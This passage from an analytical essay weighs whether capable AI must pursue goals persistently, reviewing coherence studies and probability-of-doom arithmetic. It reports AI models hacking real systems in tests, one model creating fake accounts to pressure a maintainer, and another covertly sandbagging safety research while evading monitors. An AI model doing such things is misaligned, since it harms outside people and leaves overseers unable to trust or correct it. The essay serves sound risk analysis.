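Nobody in the exchange could say exactly what "tool-like" meant. One person thought this was nearly the whole disagreement, and that researchers would need many more scientific insights to distinguish a tool from an agent. The critic answered that Soares must have based his judgment that GPT models didn't want much on something, and that people could bet on a question without a perfect definition, for example by asking a panel of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things.

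A third commenter proposed defining a tool as something that has no preferences about the outside world independent of its instructions, and a negligible chance of acting like a strong optimiser that people can't correct. Under this definition, a calculator is a tool even if someone builds it into a machine that isn't one.

The time horizons don't measure how well AIs write novels, so they can't resolve the first part of the critic's forecast. They can't resolve the second part either, because METR only gives models a task and scores the result. A test of whether a model is tool-like in the third commenter's sense would have to change or withdraw its instructions and check whether it keeps steering towards the old outcome. A model could pass or fail that test whether its time horizon was ten minutes or 100 hours.

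There is some evidence that models that are more persistent, in a narrower sense, are also better at long tasks. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built short artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared models' scores on them with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others correlated above 0.8. This is roughly what Soares would expect. But a model that is better in general will tend to do better on every test, which could produce high correlations even if persistence had no special role. The researchers' predictions of SWE-bench scores also had large error bars. And their tests measure whether a model *can* keep going when someone gives it a goal, and no one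 in the debate denies that models can do this.

### Break-ins and stalling

Several incidents in 2026 show models pursuing assigned goals harder than their developers wanted. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

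How a model behaves when it believes it is in a simulation is poor evidence of whether it cares about real victims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, looked at this more directly in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of its tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. When its researchers replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When they asked the model about the attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful.

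These cases fit behaviourist wanting well. The models met obstacles and found ways around them, including some that nobody had suggested. The replays also come closer to unrestrained consequentialism than anything in mathematics does. The model could apparently recognise the harm, but this didn't change what it did. Pessimists have long warned that an AI may describe human values well without acting on them.

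But the testers chose the target and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. None of the accounts describes a model that kept pursuing the goal after the test ended, or that tried to gain power for anything except the task. Ability also doesn't have to bring a lack of restraint, since newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. However, they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the lower attack rate hard to interpret. Better training may have made them more careful about other people, or they may have behaved well because they suspected that someone was watching.

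OpenAI found nearly the opposite problem in November. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

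The drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. An AI that put success at its assigned task above everything else would not have stalled, so GPT-6 Astra's behaviour doesn't fit unrestrained pursuit of the goals that users set.

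This behavior could fit a different kind of consequentialism. The model may have wanted the research to fail because of what it might lead to, and hidden its stalling to avoid being corrected. Or it may have been reluctant to take part, like an employee who works slowly on an assignment they dislike but has no plan to stop the project. The difference in scores doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers could try telling the model that another system will finish the work regardless. This would give the model less reason to stall if it cares about the outcome, but wouldn't change its reason if it just dislikes the work.

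Byrnes expects that enough RL will remove whatever decency a model learned from human writing. In this case, though, the gap grew during RL, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. That is some evidence against the simple idea that RL leaves a model caring only about success at its tasks. But it doesn't make a model's scruples a reassuring basis for safety, because the developers hadn't intended this behaviour, the model concealed it, and their monitors mostly missed it. A motive that competes with the assigned task can keep an AI from doing harm, but it can also lead the AI to deceive the people in charge.

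### Do capable models fail coherently?

To find out whether models are becoming more like agents with stable goals, researchers need to measure many models, or one model many times, rather than rely on individual incidents.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, it isn't pursuing anything very steadily. They used a standard way of dividing error into two parts:

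error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, if all the mistakes are consistent, to 1, if none are.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. For most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. Models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts at the same question were about as accurate as short ones but much more incoherent when they went wrong.

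Size had a more mixed effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that added size did more to point them towards the right target than to make them pursue it consistently.

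Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue the wrong goal. If so, the consequentialism premise is at least partly wrong, because it implies that AI systems will pursue outcomes more steadily as they become more capable.

One reason for caution is that a model can have high error-incoherence even if it nearly always reaches its goal. Suppose a model passes a software test in seven attempts out of ten, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average score is 0.7, so its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its error-incoherence is 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21), or 70%. For any single test scored this way, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time goes from 10% to 90% incoherent. This doesn't account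 for the result about long and short attempts, because those had similar scores.

The researchers also chose tasks with clear targets that matched what the developers wanted. They worry that if the training objective itself is wrong, consistent mistakes would make up most of the error as models improved. Pessimists are mostly concerned with these cases. For example, a model that learned to cheat on tests because cheating earned reward would be making a consistent mistake.

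Part of the paper's explanation has the same weakness as Bensinger's argument about random plans. Hägele and colleagues point out that, of all the ways a system could change from one moment to the next, vanishingly few make it act as an optimiser for a fixed goal. Vanishingly few make it prove theorems either, yet training has produced systems that do. Their more practical point is that small errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, for example, but this is usually impossible with real-world actions because they can't be undone.

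This last point brings the findings of *The Hot Mess of AI* closer to Soares's view. If errors accumulate without correction, a model with a 27-hour horizon must be correcting many of them, as Soares says anything that completes long tasks must. The paper's models are also much weaker than those METR tested in November 2026, so they may not have made corrections that later models make.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and tested how well a single utility function fit the choices. The fit was better for larger and more capable models, whose preferences were also less often circular. Money-pump arguments concern this kind of coherence, and the result gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea that capable minds approach expected utility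 maximisation.

The two results can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues measured what models choose when asked, in a format that required a choice even if the model had no settled preference. Hägele and colleagues measured how steadily models perform. An agent with goals would need a consistent ranking of outcomes, but a model could acquire one by learning from people's writing which outcomes they tend to prefer. A person may also have consistent opinions about which of two cities would be nicer to live in and never move to either. Neither experiment gave a model a chance to pursue an outcome nobody had asked for, so neither tested the parts of the premise that the doom argument relies on most.

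### Does evidence from weaker AI count?

Many pessimists would say that none of this bears much on superintelligence. Someone replying to Ngo's list argued that even chess would be unsafe with an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. It might drug the grandmaster or armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and a weak AI playing chess safely doesn't change this. Ngo answered that everyone agreed about arbitrarily powerful optimisers. He was interested in what people could safely do with *some* AI they could build, because if one of those could solve alignment, humanity would be in a good position.

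The Riemann proof revived this argument. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that the proof is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but denies that it is a reason to expect doom. In his view, AI has become capable of superhuman research before becoming broadly autonomous in the real world, and this happened by luck. Claude persistently worked through 175,000 Lean files, and nothing suggests that it hacked into a university to find someone else's solution. Snider concludes that such an AI might work just as patiently on understanding the insides of neural networks before anyone builds something too dangerous to trust.

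One reader asked Snider what he meant by "broad real-world autonomy" and how research differed from it. This is a reasonable question, because months of research on a computer involve a lot of autonomy, and the 2026 break-ins took place on computers too. The break-ins also cast some doubt on Snider's description of Claude as trustworthy enough to leave alone for weeks, though they happened in hacking tests, not in mathematics. They suggest that a model's restraint depends on its task.

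Another reader suspected that alignment only comes in a weak form, which would break as soon as a superintelligence had a strong reason to break it. If so, a superhuman alignment researcher might report that the sort of alignment people need doesn't exist. The reader admitted that this was an intuition rather than an argument, and agreed that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

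Pessimists can reasonably discount good behaviour, because an AI may leave people alone only because it is too weak to win or knows that someone is watching. Suppose a person is 90% sure of the premise in its strongest form, and thinks a system of today's strength would leave people alone in 95% of cases if the premise were true and in 99% if it were false. If the system leaves people alone, they should lower their confidence only to about 89.6%. If it tries to take control, they should raise it to about 98%. Bad behaviour is much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but a person who treats every incident as support for the premise must also treat years without a takeover attempt as some evidence against it.

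Pessimists themselves have used weaker systems as evidence. Yudkowsky argued from GPT-3, cats and human evolution, and he and Soares told the story of o1 and the broken server because they thought it showed something about later AIs. If o1's persistence is evidence of what training produces, so is GPT-6 Astra's reluctance to do its assigned work.

How much these cases count depends on whether dangerous planning arrives in a phase shift, as Soares expected, or gradually, as Shah did. After a phase shift, the behaviour of earlier systems might be a poor guide to that of later ones. If Shah is right and the premise is true, each generation of models should be a little harder to stop or redirect as models become able to work for longer. Researchers could look for this by giving successive models longer tasks and interrupting them partway through. The models would need to have no reason to think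 they were being tested, which is becoming the hardest condition to meet.

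## How much confidence can the new premise carry?

The behavior of AI systems so far doesn't settle whether capable minds must be consequentialist, so confidence in the premise varies widely. Anyone who predicts near-certain doom because of the premise has to be nearly certain of it.

### Multiplying the steps

Once very capable AI exists, the route to catastrophe requires four steps: the AI pursues outcomes without reliable restraint, those outcomes are the wrong ones, they give it enough reason to seek control, and it gains control. The probability of the whole route is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps hold.

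If the argument's four steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 98.7% to support a 95% conclusion, because 0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95. Someone who gives the consequentialism premise 70% and the other three steps 95% each gets 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 60%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments from both sides of the AI risk debate, found that they typically had four to seven premises. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims. The premise that competence brings consequentialism with it is a causal claim, so it is the kind that speakers often leave out, and people can't assign a probability to a premise they haven't noticed.

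Pessimists have an old objection to multiplying steps, which Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, used it against a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave five ways to avoid disaster, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
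- a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them
- a 70% chance that better methods do so
- a 60% chance that people notice the danger and shut the AI down
- a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity

This leaves 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

According to Harms, people who reason this way don't change their minds enough after assuming that an earlier safeguard failed. For example, if ordinary training has failed to align an AI, the problem may be harder than the blogger thought, and better methods are then more likely to fail too. Raising those methods' chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the result to 5.2%. Harms says these people also overlook other routes to the same disaster and favor middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. Harms also shows how the same habit can produce pessimism. Someone who thinks 99% is a reasonable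 chance of surviving each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of doom.

The blogger knew about the fallacy and answered that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying probabilities at all. Harms is right about how people choose their numbers, but those numbers still have to be multiplied. A pessimist can say that the later steps follow almost automatically from the earlier ones. Even if the last two steps were certain, the first two would each need a probability of about 97.5%.

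### Catastrophe by other routes

Following a single route does understate the total risk, because disaster could also happen if the premise were false. If C stands for the premise, the full calculation is

P(doom) = P(doom | C) P(C) + P(doom | not C) P(not C)

where P(doom | C) means the probability of doom if the premise is true. Suppose that doom has a 95% chance if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that the premise has a 70% chance of being true. The total is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.725. These inputs are illustrative too. Part of the increase from 60% comes from a more generous assumption about C, since three steps at 95% give only an 86% chance of doom. With 86%, the total would be about 66%.

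Harms mentions several disasters that the second term could include. People might use an obedient AI to commit a horrific act, which the blogger gave an 8% chance. One rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe. People might gradually lose control as AI outcompeted them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly divides the risk into existential outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and those that don't, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment.

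The formula also gives a way to answer Shah's question to Yudkowsky about how much his view depended on the argument from consequentialism. Suppose someone is 70% sure of the premise and 95% sure of doom. Even if doom were certain given the premise, they would have to put the chance of doom at 83% or more if the premise is false. That could be a reasonable view, but most of the case for it would have to come from other arguments.

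C must also mean the same thing throughout. Someone might be 95% sure that capable AIs will pursue goals persistently, but only 50% sure that nothing in them will override that pursuit. If she gives doom a 95% chance when nothing overrides it and a 20% chance otherwise, her total is 57.5%. If she instead uses her 95% confidence in persistence as the probability that nothing overrides the pursuit, the total rises to about 91%. Her beliefs about AI haven't changed, and the increase comes only from using "consequentialist" to mean both persistent pursuit and pursuit that nothing overrides.

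### Diagnostic dilution

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time is essentially goal-oriented behaviour, and that power helps with most goals. A 2025 critique, *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, objects to how MIRI combines these two claims. Diagnostic dilution means replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one that follows from it, and then drawing a conclusion that only the vaguer fact supports.

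The critique's first example is a flawed argument about how many children a stranger has. The answer is surely a whole number between zero and two billion, and nearly all such numbers are above a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is ignoring that the number counts children. Similarly, a vet can prescribe medicines, and many people who prescribe medicines can prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic to patients, but it doesn't follow that the vet can.

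The critique then gives the example of an AI that builds football stadiums. It has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate planning permission and put its resources into the stadium rather than a statue outside. All this is goal-directed behaviour, and according to the instrumental convergence thesis, goal-directed systems often try to eliminate agents that threaten them. But these tasks give no reason to think that a stadium builder must eliminate anyone. That conclusion arises only when the AI is described more abstractly, as a system that pursues goals.

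We can use invented numbers to illustrate how large the error could be. Suppose 950 of 1,000 goal-directed systems would eliminate people who threatened their goals. Forty of the 1,000 carry out long, useful projects, and only ten of those forty would eliminate anyone. Someone who knows only that a system is goal-directed should put the danger at 95%, but should lower that to 25% on learning that the system also carries out such projects.

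A commenter answered with a proof that this can happen only if the useful systems are a small part of the whole group. If X is being useful in this way, Y is being goal-directed and A is being dangerous, then

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

In the example, the limit is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. Only 50 systems are harmless, so if three quarters of the useful systems are harmless, at most 66 systems can be useful. If half of all goal-directed systems were useful, at least 90% of the useful ones would be dangerous. The commenter thought that systems which complete long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems, not a rare exception, so treating them as typical would introduce little error.

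The critique's author replied that the instrumental convergence thesis relies on a vague way of counting possible agents, under which any particular kind of useful behaviour would be rare. The inequality is correct, but how much it supports the argument depends on which 1,000 systems it covers. Useful systems may well be rare if goals are picked from everything imaginable, but they may be common among the systems that companies will build. In that case, someone has to show that 95% of the systems companies will build are dangerous.

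Other commenters said stadiums were too easy an example, because people already know how to build them and can check the result, which isn't true of eliminating all diseases. The author thought curing diseases would take exceptional science, negotiation and office politics, but still wouldn't require eliminating threatening agents. Another commenter pointed out that developers might accidentally train the AI to build stadiums regardless of the law, so that it threatened the mayor to get a permit. An AI that wanted to maximise a stadium's income for ever might make its tickets the world's currency. The author answered that both examples assume the AI has a certain kind of goal, while he had assumed only that it builds stadiums.

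That answer is fair, but the objection concerns only whether the argument is valid, and MIRI's conclusion could still be true. The critique suggests two ways to repair the argument. One is to consider AIs that must work while under attack, for instance in a war, since they would need to deal with threats. But an AI that defends itself against hackers needn't defend itself against its owners. The other is to claim that a smart AI with some signs of goal-directedness will generalise from them and acquire the rest.

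The second repair is close to the strongest grade of the consequentialism premise, and it should get its own probability. If the repair has a 60% chance of being true, and the stadium builder has a 95% chance of being dangerous if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false, the builder has a 67% chance of being dangerous overall. The author doubted the repair, noting that coding models sometimes cheat on tests but that he had never seen one try to talk users into easier specifications. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts come closer to that behavior, although its testers had assigned the attack.

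### The charge of circularity

Ngo had raised a related complaint in 2021, in the comments on his post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. His opponent said that the classic arguments made doom the default outcome for anyone who didn't know how AI would be built, because the vast majority of possible goals would lead to it. The opponent compared this to rolling a many-sided die. A player who thinks only one symbol is bad, then learns that all but one are, should become much more worried, even if the die is loaded.

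Ngo called the phrase "vast majority" misleading, since Bostrom had claimed only that power helps with "a wide range" of goals. He also pointed out that people who build things select a small part of what is possible. A 100-sided die illustrates both points. If 99 sides are bad and nobody knows how the die is loaded, 99% is a sensible estimate of the chance of a bad roll. If its maker was trying to make it land on the good side, and had a 30% chance of making it always do so, the estimate falls to about 69%. The estimate then depends much more on the maker's skill at loading dice than on the number of bad sides.

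Ngo's opponent said "vast majority" because whenever people had spelled out a superintelligence's goal in detail, it seemed to lead to catastrophe, even if the goal was as modest as putting one strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else. Ngo replied that he was a general intelligence himself and could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a disaster, because he can have limited goals. Nobody knows how to program either a limited or an unlimited goal into an AI, so he saw no reason to treat unlimited goals as the default.

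Ngo's opponent asked him to imagine waking up in a robot's body on another planet, where foolish aliens order him to put a berry on a plate. If he could easily overpower them and rescue his friends on Earth, he wouldn't bother with the berry. This is a good warning that an AI may obey only because it is too weak to do otherwise. But Ngo would have friends and plans from before he met the aliens, so the example doesn't show that an AI would start with far-reaching goals of its own.

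Ngo then argued directly that this reasoning is circular. Anyone who says that all but a very small region of possible goals leads to disaster, he argued, is assuming that goals are unbounded and consequentialist by default, and then concluding that other goals are hard to get. He added that a good argument from coherence theorems would remove the circularity, but that critics of those arguments had received no replies.

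His opponent agreed that this was the crux. It didn't seem circular to him, but he admitted there was a good chance he was wrong. He also gave a 50% chance that the classic arguments had made people too pessimistic. The charge of circularity is fair against an argument that only counts goals, but it doesn't apply to Soares's argument about long tasks, which gives a separate reason to expect persistence. Soares's argument doesn't establish, however, that an AI's goals will be unbounded.

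### Published estimates and their grounds

MIRI strongly accepts the premise. *The Problem* bases the MIRI leadership's figure of more than 90% on the premise and on the claims that a superintelligence's goals will be wrong and that wrong goals are lethal. Harms traces his own pessimism, and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, to another source, their years of searching for solutions without finding any. He thinks non-experts are making a mistake if they become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares just from reading the pair's short book.

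A failed search is evidence that no solution exists, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if it did. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable solution exists, and that the searchers had a 50% chance of finding it if so. Their failure should raise the probability that there is no solution to 67%. For that probability to reach 95%, the searchers would need to have had about a 95% chance of finding a solution if one existed. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that people easily confuse not knowing of a solution with there being none. He grew up amid fears of overpopulation that birth control, urbanisation and better food production later eased. MIRI can answer that its argument only requires that no solution will arrive in time.

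Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of the premise, since he expects people to build superintelligent agents. His estimate of doom is low mainly because he is optimistic about training and about people noticing warnings. His total including misuse is still about 10%.

Amodei rejects the premise as the pessimists state it and worries instead about strange behaviour that training can produce. Yet he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). So a person can doubt the premise and still arrive at a figure close to the 20% used earlier as the chance of doom without the premise.

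Many well-known estimates of the probability of doom are given without a stated view on the premise. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports figures from about 20% for Elon Musk to 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For a route to doom with four equally likely steps to have a 99.99% probability, each step would need a probability of 99.9975%. Hinton gave 10–20% but called such numbers a "gut feeling". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

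In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers present risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the number sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at everything.

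These figures don't all measure the same thing. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Nielsen objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. For example, someone might expect a 90% chance of doom without strict laws and 20% with them, and think such laws have a 40% chance of passing. Their overall figure is 62%, but they could report either 90% or 62% from the same beliefs.

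The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave no figure. In early 2025, his main argument against worrying was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026, he had come to think that his earlier arguments had well-known answers, but he was still too uncertain to recommend any particular position (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

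### What would justify near-certainty?

Near-certainty about how all capable minds work would require something like a proof, a well-tested theory or a long record of correct predictions.

A proof that general competence must be consequentialist would need a definition of competence that doesn't already include choosing actions by their outcomes. Coherence theorems are the best-known candidates, but they don't even establish plan selection. Tarsney observed that earlier work hadn't produced a satisfactory general argument even for the claim that power is a convergent goal, and that getting from that claim to catastrophe takes two more significant premises. Someone would also have to show that the proof applies to real AI. A participant in the 2021 exchange pointed out that the existing theorems about power-seeking describe optimal agents, which trained agents may not resemble.

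A theory can justify great confidence without a proof if it keeps passing tests that it could have failed. Nielsen's example is time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity. It seemed obviously wrong to him as a teenager, but he couldn't explain many facts about the world without it. Physicists didn't split into lasting camps over it the way AI experts have over extinction. Nielsen thinks the arguments on both sides of the extinction debate are weak because the subject is so difficult. A detailed route to extinction might help someone carry it out, a convincing warning might lead people to prevent the disaster, and a route that humans can describe doesn't require superhuman intelligence. These are good excuses for being vague about how an AI would kill everyone, but weaker ones for being vague about how capable minds choose their actions, which researchers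 can study without designing a weapon.

Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The premise has implications for weaker systems, but few forecasts so far have been precise enough to count clearly for or against it. Laplace's rule of succession suggests how long a record would have to be to justify high confidence. After *n* successes and no failures, someone who began with no opinion should give the next test a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Reaching 98.7% would take about 77 successes in a row.

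The rule also assumes that the next test resembles the earlier ones. MIRI denies that this holds for an AI with a real chance to take over. If MIRI is right, successful predictions about today's models provide less support for confident predictions about superintelligence.
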